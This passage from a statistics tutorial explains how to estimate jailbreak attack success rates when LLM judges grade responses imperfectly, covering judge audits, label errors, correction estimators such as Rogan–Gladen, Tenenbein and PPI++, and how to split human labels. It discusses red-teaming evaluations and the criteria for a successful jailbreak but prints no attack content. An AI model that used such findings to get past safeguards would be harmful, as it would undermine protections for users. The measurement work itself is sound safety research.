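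A sample can be most misleading when it contains no missed successes. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, audited its two judges on equal numbers of judged successes and judged failures. People agreed with one judge on 94% of the cases and with the other on 98%, and every disagreement was a false positive. *Defense-as-Skill* rightly cautions that confirming every sampled failure does not prove a zero error rate. Suppose that a judge marks 100 successes in 10,000 responses, 60 of them real, and that people check 100 of the judged failures and confirm them all. By the rule of three, up to about 3% of the judged failures could still be wrong. That would be 297 missed successes among 9,900 judged failures, and the judge's sensitivity could be as low as 17%.

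Selection can also happen before anyone draws a sample. Some attacks stop generating as soon as a judge signals success. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this judge then influences which responses a second grader sees. To measure the judge's errors, a team needs to save the responses from every attempt.

### Grading only the disputed cases

A team with two judges may send human annotators only the responses on which the judges disagree. This uses the annotators' time well if the goal is to correct individual labels, but it can't measure accuracy because the annotators never see responses on which both judges make the same mistake. In the earlier example with correlated errors, such responses were about 9% of the total.

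A subtler version starts from a proper dual-graded sample and rechecks only the cases where the judge and the person disagreed. Timm and colleagues had 84 such cases, of which 74 were apparent misses and 10 were apparent false positives. Reviewers graded them again without seeing the judge's verdict, the first label or the type of dispute. They agreed with the judge on 16 of the apparent misses and 2 of the apparent false positives. Agreement rose from 86% to 89%, and the share of missed successes fell from 28.5% to 23.6%.

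The new labels are probably better than the old ones, but the procedure can only raise agreement, because the 516 responses on which judge and annotator had agreed kept their labels. Some of those labels may be wrong too. If a second review had changed 3% of them, agreement would have dropped back to about 86%. Medical statisticians call this practice discrepant analysis and have long argued about the bias it introduces. A team can avoid most of the bias by including a random sample of the undisputed cases in the second round and weighting the results.

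### Errors in the reference labels

All these calculations treat the reference label as the truth. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people either agree on this label or settle their disagreements by a protocol fixed in advance.

Mistakes in the reference labels usually make a judge look less accurate than it is. *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests* describes this effect for medical tests and adds that the estimated prevalence can be too high or too low. The effect is largest when successes are rare. Suppose that 2% of responses are true successes and that the annotators have a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.98. In 10,000 responses, they would correctly label 190 of the 200 true successes and mislabel 196 failures as successes. A perfect judge would agree with only 190 of their 386 success labels, so its measured sensitivity would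 be 49%. The annotators would put the success rate at 3.9%, nearly twice its true value.

This calculation assumes that the judge and the annotators err independently. If both mistake the same fluent but useless answers for successes, the judge looks more accurate than it is.

Using a stronger language model as the reference method risks this second problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) looked at tests with known answers and scored models by their agreement with a judge model. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. It underrated models more accurate than itself.

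Written criteria remove some errors before grading starts. Timm and colleagues told annotators to count a response as a success only if it gave specific, usable guidance and stayed relevant to the attacker's original goal. For highly technical requests, the response also had to be concrete enough for a specialist to check. Whether it opened by refusing or agreeing did not determine the grade. Five annotators first graded the same ten examples, discussed their differences and refined the instructions. The judge should follow the same criteria as the annotators.

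Annotators should also grade without seeing the judge's verdict. Someone who knows the verdict may lean towards it in doubtful cases, which would make both measured error rates too low.

Extra annotators show how reliable the labels are. In the FAR.AI study, a second person graded 20% of the sample, and the two sets of labels had a kappa of 0.80. If three annotators each made independent errors on 5% of responses, their majority vote would be wrong on about 0.7%. The gain is smaller in practice because people tend to make mistakes on the same difficult responses. Voting also doesn't help when all the annotators lack the knowledge needed to grade a response. The FAR.AI annotators were experts in attacking models but not in chemistry or biology, and they judged whether an answer was specific enough to check rather than whether it was correct.

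Some responses are ambiguous under any criterion. For one of the two sets of labels that Mu used, three annotators graded each response as failed, partially successful or successful, and the majority decided. Their reliability on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that takes account of ordered grades, was 0.823. Mu counted partial successes as successes, which affects both the true rate and the judge's error rates. If 8 of the 40 true successes in the running example were only partial, a stricter criterion would lower the reference rate from 20% to 16%, and every partial success that the judge had marked as a success would change from a true positive to a false positive. A team that keeps the three grades can report the results under both criteria.

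Mu also cautions that each set of labels came from researchers who had proposed one of the judges under test, so the labels and that judge may reflect the same idea of what a successful jailbreak is. Mu therefore gives more weight to results that hold on both sets. JADES had the lowest false positive rate on both, with 5.8% on the set from its own developers and 3.9% on the other.

### Two fallible graders and no truth

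Sometimes no grader is reliable enough to serve as the reference. *Estimating the error rates of diagnostic tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that researchers can estimate the error rates of two imperfect tests without a reference if they apply both tests to each person sampled from two populations with different rates of disease. For jailbreaks, the two populations could be the responses to a weak attack and to a strong one.

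We again compare the number of independent counts with the number of unknowns. Two graders who mark the same responses produce four combinations of verdicts, and three of the four counts can vary freely. The unknowns are the true rate for each attack and the sensitivity and specificity of each grader.

| Design | Independent counts | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| One grader, one attack | 1 | 3 |
| Two graders, one attack | 3 | 5 |
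| Two graders, two attacks | 6 | 6 |
| Three graders, one attack | 7 | 7 |

In general, R graders need at least R/(2ᴿ⁻¹ − 1) populations, a rule that *Latent class models for Echinococcus multilocularis diagnosis in foxes in Switzerland* attributes to Hui and Walter. Swapping the meanings of success and failure fits the data equally well, so the team must also assume that the graders do better than chance.

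*Evaluation of three 3ABC ELISAs for foot-and-mouth disease non-structural antibodies* lists the three assumptions behind the method. The populations must have different true rates, and Lewis and Torgerson warn that the estimates can be very poor if the rates are similar. Each grader must have the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations, which is doubtful for two attacks that produce different kinds of response. The third assumption is conditional independence. Once one knows whether a response is a true success, learning one grader's verdict must not change the probability of the other's. For true successes, this means

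Pr(both mark a success) = sensitivity₁ × sensitivity₂.

Shared errors break this rule and can badly distort the estimates. In the extreme case, two judges with the running example's error rates make exactly the same mistakes. They never disagree, and under conditional independence the best explanation for perfect agreement is that both are perfect. The method would then estimate a sensitivity and specificity of 1 for each judge and a success rate of 30%, when the true rate is 20%.

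Analysts can add a term to the formula for the extra agreement. If two judges have sensitivities of 0.90 and their errors on true successes have a correlation of 0.56, the probability that both mark a true success is about 0.86, compared with 0.81 if their errors were independent. But each added term is another unknown, so the team needs more graders or more populations to estimate it. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) avoids assumptions about independence by computing every evaluation that is logically consistent with the judges' answers. That set can rule out some claims about the judges, but it usually can't single out one true rate because it includes correlated errors of every possible size.

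Lewis and Torgerson consider conditional independence between medical tests plausible only if the tests rely on different biology, such as a visual examination of organs and a test for genetic material. By that standard, a person and a language model are a better pair than two language models. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted labels to estimate each judge's accuracy and find the errors that judges share. A team with such labels can measure its judge's sensitivity and specificity directly, without assuming independence.

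## Correcting the rate and combining both errors in one interval

Once a team has estimated the judge's error rates from a dual-graded sample, it can invert the bias formula to estimate the true rate from the judged rate. This estimate depends on two samples, the many responses that only the judge graded and the few that people also graded, so its interval has to allow for chance in both. The interval's width can also depend heavily on the correction method. In the invented running example, the same data give a half-width of 4 percentage points with one method and 7 with another.

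### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

The expected judged rate is (1 − specificity) + J × θ, where J is Youden's J. Subtracting the false positive rate and dividing by J gives

θ̂ = (p + specificity − 1)/J.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for disease screening, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges. In the running example it gives

(0.30 + 0.85 − 1)/0.75 = 0.15/0.75 = 0.20.

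Subtracting 0.15 removes the false positives this judge would report even if no attack worked, and dividing by 0.75 corrects for how much the judge shrinks differences between success rates.

This estimate would be right on average if the team knew the judge's error rates exactly, but estimating them introduces a small bias because J is in the denominator. Lee and colleagues consider a judge whose sensitivity and specificity both equal q, and a dual-graded sample with equal numbers of true successes and failures. The corrected rate is less biased than the raw judged rate once the sample is larger than about 2q/(2q − 1)², which is 5 responses when q is 0.80 and 110 when q is 0.55.

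An estimate with less bias can still be further from the truth in a typical study. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* cites a 2003 veterinary analysis that found the correction can increase the mean squared error. This happens when the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancel. If the true rate in the running example were 55%, the expected judged rate would be 56.25%. The judged rate's typical error would be 1.7 points, compared with 3.5 for the corrected rate. But a team can know that the errors nearly cancel only by estimating θ in some other way.

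### The variance of the corrected rate

The delta method is a standard way to find the variance of a quantity calculated from several estimates. A small error in one input changes the result by about the size of that error times the slope of the formula with respect to that input. Differentiating the Rogan–Gladen formula gives slopes of 1/J for the judged rate, (1 − θ)/J for specificity and −θ/J for sensitivity. If the errors in the three inputs are independent, the variance of the result is the sum of the inputs' variances, each multiplied by its squared slope:

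Var(θ̂) ≈ (1/J²) × [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁ ]

Here m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of true failures and true successes in the dual-graded sample. To keep the samples independent, n is the number of responses that people did not grade. The running example has 1,800 of these, including 540 judged successes, so p is still 0.30.

| Source of error | Calculation | Value | Share |
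|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-graded sample | 0.30 × 0.70/1,800 | 0.000117 | 16% |
| Specificity | 0.80² × 0.85 × 0.15/160 | 0.000510 | 71% |
| Sensitivity | 0.20² × 0.90 × 0.10/40 | 0.000090 | 13% |

The sum is 0.000717. Dividing by J², or 0.5625, gives 0.00127, so the standard error is 0.036 and the 95% interval is 0.20 ± 0.070. This interval is three and a half times as wide as the one around the judged rate, which was 0.280 to 0.320 and did not contain the true rate.

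Specificity contributes most of the variance even though the team measured it on four times as many responses as sensitivity. Four out of five responses are true failures, so an error in the specificity estimate affects most of the test. Even unlimited machine grading would reduce the half-width only from 0.070 to 0.064, so the split between machine and human grading is worth calculating separately.

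### An adjustment for small samples

This variance formula has the same weakness as the Wald interval for a single rate. If the judge had caught all 40 true successes in the sample, the sensitivity term would be zero.

Lee and colleagues therefore use an adjustment that Lang and Reiczigel proposed in 2014. Like the Agresti–Coull interval, it adds imaginary results to each sample before calculating anything:

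- judged rate: (np + z²/2)/(n + z²), with n + z² in place of n
- specificity: (true negatives + 1)/(m₀ + 2), with m₀ + 2 in place of m₀
- sensitivity: (true positives + 1)/(m₁ + 2), with m₁ + 2 in place of m₁

The team recalculates θ̂, J and the variance from these values. It then moves the centre of the interval by

d = 2z² × [ θ̂ × sens(1 − sens)/(m₁ + 2) − (1 − θ̂) × spec(1 − spec)/(m₀ + 2) ]

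and cuts off any part of the interval below 0 or above 1.

In the running example, the adjusted specificity is 137/162, or 0.846, and the adjusted sensitivity is 37/42, or 0.881. The adjusted estimate is 0.201, d is −0.001 and the half-width is 0.073, so the interval runs from 0.127 to 0.273. With so many labels, the adjustment makes little difference. If the dual-graded sample had only 50 responses in the same proportions, the adjustment would raise the half-width from 0.131 to 0.152.

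### Using the reference labels as outcomes

The Rogan–Gladen estimator uses the 200 reference labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. Those labels alone also give an estimate of 0.20 for the true rate, with a half-width of 0.055 under the normal approximation. This interval ignores the judge completely, yet it is narrower than the Rogan–Gladen interval.

Tenenbein's double-sampling estimator, from 1970, uses the labels in both roles. It takes the share of true successes within each judge verdict and weights the two shares by how often the judge gives that verdict in the whole test. Let a be the share among judged successes (the judge's precision), b the share among judged failures and P the judged rate over all N responses. Then

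θ̂ = P × a + (1 − P) × b.

In the running example, a is 36/60, b is 4/140 and P is 600/2,000, so the estimate is 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.0286, or 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.20. The first term is the rate of judged successes that are real, and the second is the rate of successes the judge missed.

Errors in P, a and b each shift the estimate. The slope for P is a − b, the slope for a is P and the slope for b is 1 − P. About mP of the m dual-graded responses are judged successes and m(1 − P) are judged failures, so the delta method gives

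Var(θ̂) ≈ (a − b)² P(1 − P)/N + [ P a(1 − a) + (1 − P) b(1 − b) ]/m.

A simplification comes from splitting the total variance of the true outcomes, θ(1 − θ), into two parts. The quantity (a − b)² P(1 − P) is the part that the judge's verdict explains. As a share of the total, it equals K, the squared correlation between the verdict and the reference label. The expression in square brackets is the part that remains among responses with the same verdict, and its share is 1 − K. Substituting these gives Tenenbein's formula:

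Var(θ̂) ≈ θ(1 − θ) × [ (1 − K)/m + K/N ].

All N responses help estimate the part that the judge explains, but only the m human-graded ones help estimate the rest. K is 1 for a perfect judge, which gives the variance of N human labels, and 0 for a useless judge, which gives the variance of m human labels. K also equals J²θ(1 − θ)/[P(1 − P)], which is 0.09/0.21, or 0.43, in the running example. The variance is then 0.16 × (0.57/200 + 0.43/2,000), or 0.00049, and the half-width is 0.043.

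Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the method takes the judged rate on the responses that people did not grade and adds the average difference, reference label minus judge's verdict, in the dual-graded sample. In the running example, that difference is +1 for the 4 missed successes, −1 for the 24 false positives and 0 for everything else, which averages −0.10. The corrected estimate is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20.

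The variance of the corrected rate is the variance of the judged rate plus the variance of the average difference. A single difference has variance 28/200 − 0.10², or 0.13, so the total is 0.21/1,800 + 0.13/200, or 0.00077. The half-width is 0.054, barely better than the 0.055 from the human labels alone. If the judge's specificity were 0.80 instead of 0.85, the half-width would be 0.060, wider than with the human labels alone.

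The tuned version, PPI++, prevents this by deciding how far to trust the judge. It starts from the average reference label in the dual-graded sample, Ȳ, and adds a fraction λ of the gap between two judged rates:

θ̂ = Ȳ + λ × (judged rate elsewhere − judged rate in the dual-graded sample).

With λ = 0 this is the human labels alone, and with λ = 1 it is plain prediction-powered inference. For any λ fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased and has variance

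θ(1 − θ)/m + λ²P(1 − P)(1/n + 1/m) − 2λJθ(1 − θ)/m.

The λ that minimises this expression is [n/(n + m)] × Jθ(1 − θ)/[P(1 − P)]. In the running example it is 0.9 × 0.12/0.21, or 0.51, which gives a half-width of 0.043, the same as Tenenbein's.

The match is expected. Chen and colleagues derive the most precise estimator in large samples, and for yes-or-no verdicts it reduces to Tenenbein's weighted average. They prove that PPI++ with the best λ has the same large-sample variance. Maximum likelihood, which finds the values of θ, sensitivity and specificity that make the observed counts most probable, also has this variance. Shen and colleagues obtain the same variance, again in terms of the squared correlation. A team with yes-or-no labels therefore loses no large-sample precision by using Tenenbein's estimator, which requires only simple arithmetic.

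### Why the same labels give different widths

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that Rogan–Gladen also belongs to the PPI++ family: it equals the formula above with λ = 1/J, or 1.33 in the running example. The four methods therefore differ only in how much they adjust the estimate when the judge marks a higher share of responses as successes in the dual-graded sample than elsewhere.

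A team that draws 200 responses at random won't always get exactly 60 judged successes. Suppose it gets 68, or 34%, of which 41 are true positives and 27 are false positives. The 132 judged failures include 4 missed successes, so people find 45 successes in the sample, or 22.5%. The judged rate among the other 1,800 responses is still 30%, which suggests that the sample has a higher share of successes than the test as a whole. The last column of the table gives each method's estimate from this draw, which can be compared with the true rate of 20%.

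| Method | λ | Half-width in the running example | Human labels needed to match it | Estimate from the unlucky draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 0.055 | 200 | 22.5% |
| Tenenbein or PPI++ | 0.51 | 0.043 | 326 | 20.4% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1 | 0.054 | 209 | 18.5% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.33 | 0.070 | 126 | 17.1% |

A judged success is real 60% of the time and a judged failure is a missed success 3% of the time, so each extra judged success in the sample adds about 0.57 true successes on average. Four extra points of judged successes should therefore lower the estimate by about 2.3 points, or slightly less because the judged rate elsewhere is also uncertain. An estimate from the human labels alone includes no such correction. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the full 4 points, as if every judged success were real, and Rogan–Gladen subtracts 5.4. Both methods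 overcorrect for ordinary variation in the sample, which adds error to the estimate.

Rogan–Gladen reacts so strongly because it makes no use of the fact that the 200 responses are a random draw from the test. This is a waste when they are one, and an advantage when the judge's error rates come from a different set of responses. With an unlimited supply of judge verdicts, its variance is

θ(1 − θ) × (1/K − 1)/m,

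which is smaller than the variance of the human labels alone only if K is greater than one half. The running example's judge, with a K of 0.43, isn't good enough.

Lee and colleagues derive the same condition in terms of the judge's sensitivity and specificity. If the two are equal, both must be above 0.85 even at a true rate of 50%, which is the most favourable case. They tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous models' answers and pick the better one. None met the condition, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini met it. Correcting a judge's grades is therefore not always better than using the human labels alone.

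K also depends on how often the attack works. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 has a K of 0.79 when 20% of attacks succeed, but only 0.27 when 1% do, because most of the responses it marks as successes are then failures. A judge that substitutes well for people on a strong attack can therefore be a poor substitute on a weak one.

### Coverage in simulations and on human votes

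Lee and colleagues tested the adjusted Rogan–Gladen interval on simulated data from a judge with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9. Each data set had 1,000 judge-only responses and 200 dual-graded ones, and half of the dual-graded responses were true successes. They generated 10,000 data sets at each of 21 true rates from 0 to 1. The adjusted interval's coverage was close to 95% at every true rate. The ordinary interval around the judged rate had coverage near zero, except at a few true rates where the judge's errors roughly cancelled.

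An interval can have correct coverage and still be too wide to be informative. In this simulation, at a true rate of 20%, the variance formula gives a half-width of about 13 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for the usual interval from 200 randomly drawn human labels.

They also tested the method on real Chatbot Arena votes, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and the human vote as the reference label. They estimated how often people preferred a given model's answer, so the results have no direct bearing on jailbreaks, where a judge makes different mistakes. For each of six models, they put a random 10% of the comparisons in the dual-graded sample, treated the rest as judge-only, and repeated this 100 times. The intervals had coverage between 95% and 99%, and their average full width ranged from 0.18 to 0.27. With 100 repetitions, an observed coverage has a standard error of about 2 points,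 so the differences in coverage between models may be due to chance.

Chen and colleagues compared the methods in simulations with 2,000 responses per data set, true rates from 10% to 90%, and judges with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. People graded 1%, 5% or 10% of the responses. In 1,000 repetitions of each setting, all the corrected methods had roughly the intended 90% coverage, though the Rogan–Gladen intervals tended to cover the true rate too often when there were few labels. The widths differed far more. PPI++ and the efficient estimator typically gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than those of plain prediction-powered inference. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++ and the efficient estimator.

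These intervals use a log-odds transformation, which also suits low attack success rates. The team computes the interval for ln[θ/(1 − θ)], with a standard error of SE/[θ̂(1 − θ̂)], and converts the two ends back to rates, which always lie between 0 and 1. For Tenenbein's estimate in the running example, the interval runs from 0.160 to 0.247, compared with 0.157 to 0.243 without the transformation.

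On newer Chatbot Arena votes, Chen and colleagues estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They again dual-graded a random 10%, or 41 to 49 comparisons. Over 1,000 random splits, Rogan–Gladen intervals covered the true value every time, but their average full width was 0.76 to 0.96, so they excluded little of the possible range. Prediction-powered intervals were 0.35 to 0.44 wide. PPI++, the efficient estimator and maximum likelihood gave intervals 0.27 to 0.30 wide that covered the true value in close to 90% of splits.

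The ranking agrees with the theory, but even the top-ranked methods helped little here. By the normal approximation, a 90% interval from the 41 to 49 human votes alone would be at most 0.24 to 0.26 wide, slightly narrower than the best corrected intervals. The judges were too weak to help, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. Their K was at most about 0.2, and even in theory a K that low narrows the interval by only about a tenth. Anyone publishing an interval from one of these methods should therefore report the human-only interval beside it, so that readers can see how much the judge contributed.

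### Bootstrap and Bayesian intervals

A bootstrap interval avoids variance formulas. The team draws 200 responses with replacement from the dual-graded sample, keeping each judge verdict with its reference label, and draws 1,800 verdicts with replacement from the judge-only responses. It calculates the corrected rate from the two resamples and repeats this thousands of times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the corrected rates are the ends of the interval. Resampling only the judge's verdicts would leave out the uncertainty in its error rates, which is most of the total uncertainty for Rogan–Gladen in the running example.

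*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* uses this method with 10,000 repetitions for every estimator it compares. The same code also works for differences between models and for percentage changes. When a judge grades the same answer five times, the paper averages the five verdicts before resampling.

In a Bayesian version, the team describes each unknown rate with a distribution and calculates θ from random draws. Ausvet's *Simulated true prevalence estimates from survey testing with an imperfect test*, an online calculator for animal diseases, uses Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1) for a test that was right on x of n known cases. For the judge in the running example, sensitivity is Beta(37, 5) and specificity is Beta(137, 25). Their means are 37/42 and 137/162, the same values that Lang and Reiczigel's adjustment gives. Applying the Rogan–Gladen formula to draws of sensitivity, specificity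 and the judged rate gives an interval of about 0.12 to 0.27.

Tenenbein's estimator has an equally simple Bayesian form. If the dual-graded responses are a random draw and the priors are uniform, the distributions are

P ~ Beta(601, 1401), a ~ Beta(37, 25) and b ~ Beta(5, 137).

The team draws one value from each, calculates P × a + (1 − P) × b, and repeats this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results run from about 0.16 to 0.25, which is almost exactly the same as the log-odds interval.

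The choice of prior for b matters more when successes are rare. If people check 190 judged failures and find no missed successes, the uniform prior still gives b a posterior mean of 1/192, or about 0.5%. That adds about half a percentage point to the estimated rate, which is harmless at 20% but would double an estimate of 0.5%.

### Where the corrections fail

The Rogan–Gladen estimator becomes unstable when J is close to zero because it divides by J. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* gives an example in which Mistral Large graded Gemma 3 12B's answers to biology questions. The estimated J was 0.09, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25, so the data could not rule out that the judge's grades carried no information. With about 240 labelled answers, the Rogan–Gladen interval for the share of correct answers ran from 0% to 100%. The PPI++ interval from the same labels was 75.5%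 to 85.5%, and the true share was 76.6%. PPI++ remains stable because the best λ shrinks as J does, so the estimate relies more on the human labels.

Rogan–Gladen can also produce impossible rates. If the running example's judge marked only 12% of another model's responses as successes, the formula would give (0.12 + 0.85 − 1)/0.75, or −4%. A judged rate below the false positive rate always gives a negative estimate, and one above the sensitivity gives an estimate over 100%. This can happen by chance, and a model that resists every attack should get a negative estimate about half the time. It can also happen because the judge's error rates don't apply to these responses.

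The usual remedy for a negative estimate is to truncate it to zero, but this makes the estimates too high on average. Ge and colleagues simulated samples of 10 people with a true disease rate of 10%. The truncated estimates averaged 11.4% for a test with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and 13.7% for a test with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.85. Anyone who averages corrected rates over many models or kinds of harm should therefore average them before truncating.

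Rare successes cause problems for every method described here. If 1% of attacks succeed, a random sample of 200 responses has a 13% chance of containing no successes. The sensitivity estimate is then 0/0, so the plain Rogan–Gladen formula cannot be computed. The adjusted version sets sensitivity to one half, based entirely on the two imaginary results. Tenenbein's estimate is zero, and both its variance formula and the bootstrap give an interval of zero width. In a 2023 abstract listed by Stanford Health Care, Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues warned that large-sample formulas and the conventional bootstrap may both be invalid for estimating a low COVID-19 prevalence with an imperfect test. The Bayesian version gives an interval with some width, but with so few successes, much of that width comes from the prior.

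A more common mistake is to treat the judge's sensitivity and specificity as known exactly. Another online calculator from Ausvet computes its confidence limits this way, which is reasonable for a medical test that its manufacturer validated on a very large sample. For a judge checked on 200 responses, this assumption removes two of the three variance terms. The running example's half-width would fall from 0.070 to 0.028, and the nominal 95% interval would cover the true rate only about 57% of the time. More machine grading would lower the coverage further.

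A mistake about specificity usually biases the estimate more than an equal mistake about sensitivity. If the team in the running example assumed a specificity of 0.90 instead of 0.85, its estimate would rise from 20% to 25%. Assuming a sensitivity of 0.95 instead of 0.90 would lower it to 18.75%, an error a quarter of the size. Shen and colleagues prove that fixing a judge's error rates at wrong values leaves a bias that more data cannot remove. For small mistakes, they find that an error in the false positive rate (1 − specificity) biases the estimate (1 − θ)/θ times as much as an equal error in sensitivity, where θ is the true success rate. This ratio is 4 when the true rate is 20% and 99 when it is 1%.

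As a compromise, they propose restricting the error rates to a plausible range and estimating them within it. Their method builds a 75% Bayesian interval for each error rate from the dual-graded sample, then runs maximum likelihood inside those limits. In a test that estimated how often Alpaca-7B gives unsafe responses, this reduced the mean squared error by around 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, roughly what a tenth more human labels would achieve. The gain was largest when labels were scarce. However, the method uses the same labels twice, to set the limits and to estimate θ, and their theory doesn't cover this reuse. A team that needs a dependable 95% interval is therefore safer with Tenenbein's.

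## How many responses to grade by machine and by hand

Machine grading is cheap, so a team that wants a narrower interval may simply run more prompts through the judge. Tenenbein's variance formula shows why this soon stops helping:

Var(θ̂) ≈ θ(1 − θ) × [ (1 − K)/m + K/N ]

Here m is the number of dual-graded responses, N is the total number of responses the judge graded, and K is the squared correlation between the judge's verdict and the reference label. Increasing N shrinks only the second term. The first term depends on the human labels and the quality of the judge, and it limits how narrow the interval can get.

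### The floor

In the invented running example, θ is 0.20, K is 0.43 and m is 200. With unlimited machine grading, the half-width is

1.96 × √(0.16 × 0.57/200) = 0.042.

The table shows how quickly the interval approaches this floor when the 200 human labels stay the same.

| Responses graded by the judge | Half-width for the judged rate | Tenenbein | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.040 | 0.048 | 0.094 |
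| 1,000 | 0.028 | 0.045 | 0.077 |
| 2,000 | 0.020 | 0.043 | 0.070 |
| 10,000 | 0.009 | 0.042 | 0.065 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.042 | 0.064 |

The interval for the judged rate keeps narrowing as more responses are graded, but it centers on 0.30 instead of 0.20. With 2,000 responses, Tenenbein's interval is within 4% of its floor, and 8,000 more would reduce the half-width by barely a tenth of a percentage point. For this judge, about seven machine-graded responses per human label are enough to come within 5% of the floor.

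### How many human labels a given width requires

Setting N to infinity and solving for m gives the smallest dual-graded sample that can reach a half-width h:

m = 1.96² × θ(1 − θ)(1 − K)/h²

With human labels alone, the factor 1 − K drops out. For the Rogan–Gladen estimator, the variances that Chen and colleagues derive imply that 1/K − 1 replaces 1 − K. The running example then needs the following numbers of human labels.

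| Half-width | Tenenbein | Human labels alone | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 141 | 246 | 328 |
| 0.03 | 391 | 683 | 911 |
| 0.02 | 879 | 1,537 | 2,049 |
| 0.01 | 3,513 | 6,147 | 8,196 |

With only 2,000 machine-graded responses, Tenenbein's estimator needs somewhat more human labels: 149 for a half-width of 0.05, 458 for 0.03 and about 1,310 for 0.02. A half-width of 0.01 is impossible with this sample, because even if people graded all 2,000 responses, the half-width would be 0.018.

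A more accurate judge reduces the number of grades needed. The next table keeps the true rate at 20% and the half-width at 0.05. Human grading alone would take 246 labels to reach that half-width. The last row uses the error rates of the MLCommons judge from the benchmark by Maple and colleagues.

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | K | Tenenbein | Rogan–Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better judge (invented) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 66 | 91 |
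| Running example | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 141 | 328 |
| MLCommons judge | 0.836 | 0.621 | 0.13 | 213 | 1,588 |

With Tenenbein's estimator, the better judge saves almost three quarters of the human labels and the MLCommons judge saves about an eighth. With the Rogan–Gladen estimator, using the weakest judge takes more than six times as many labels as ignoring it.

The smallest figures are optimistic. A random sample of 66 responses would contain about 13 true successes, of which the better judge would miss less than one on average. The large-sample formula is unreliable with counts that low, so a team should treat 66 as a minimum.

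### Checking more of the judged successes

Most labels in a random sample go to judged failures, which make up 70% of the responses in the running example. Nearly all of these are true failures, so each label adds little information. Judged successes are much less predictable, because 60% are real and 40% are false alarms.

Survey statisticians use a rule called Neyman allocation, which divides a sample among groups in proportion to each group's share of all responses multiplied by the standard deviation of the true outcomes within it.

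| | Weight | Share of true successes | Spread | Weight × spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged successes | 0.30 | 0.600 | 0.490 | 0.147 |
| Judged failures | 0.70 | 0.029 | 0.167 | 0.117 |

The products add up to 0.264, and judged successes account for 56% of that. Dividing the human labels in this proportion gives a variance from human grading of 0.264²/m, compared with 0.091/m for a random draw. The labels needed fall from 141 to about 107 for a half-width of 0.05, and from 391 to about 297 for 0.03. An equal split between the two verdicts needs 109 labels for a half-width of 0.05, so in this example a team that doesn't know the spreads can take half from each and need only about two more labels.

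The team must then weight the results by each verdict's share of the whole test, as in the earlier example with 100 responses of each kind. It should also check how many missed successes the sample contains. A sample of 107 includes about 47 judged failures, among which 1.3 missed successes are expected, and there is a 26% chance that it contains none. In that case, the variance formula uses a miss rate of zero, and the interval is too narrow. With the 141 labels of the random draw, the chance of this is 6%.

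Similar work on medical data, including *Optimal Multi-Wave Validation of Secondary Use Data with Outcome and Exposure Misclassification* (2021), gives the same general advice. In that paper, the best designs took extra subjects from the less common groups, and more so when the measurement being checked was often wrong. A version that used its first 200 checks as a pilot divided the subjects in a similar but less extreme way.

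The sample that best estimates the overall success rate may give poor estimates for each kind of harm. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) examines this conflict in estimating dollar totals, overall and by year, from administrative texts read by machine. With 100 texts for human review, the allocation designed for the overall total had a typical error of 5.6% on that total and 10.9% on the worst year. An allocation designed to improve the least precise estimate had errors of 6.0% and 9.9%. With 200 texts, the second allocation was still less precise on the total but no longer improved the worst year. A team that plans to publish separate rates should therefore calculate the expected width of each rate's confidence interval before it draws the sample.

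### Dividing labels by true status

Lee and colleagues divide the labels differently, between true successes and true failures. Their rule is meant for the Rogan–Gladen estimator, whose variance depends on how many of each the dual-graded sample contains:

m₀ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √κ × m₁

Here m₀ is the number of true failures, m₁ is the number of true successes, p is the judged rate, and κ is the false positive rate divided by the share of successes the judge misses. More labels go to true failures when the judged rate is low or when the judge makes many false positives.

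Since κ is unknown at the start, Lee and colleagues begin with a pilot, for example ten responses of each true status. They add one imaginary correct verdict and one imaginary error to each group, calculate κ and set

m₁ = m/[1 + (1/p − 1)√κ],

while keeping at least the pilot's number in each group. In their simulations, this gave shorter intervals than an equal split.

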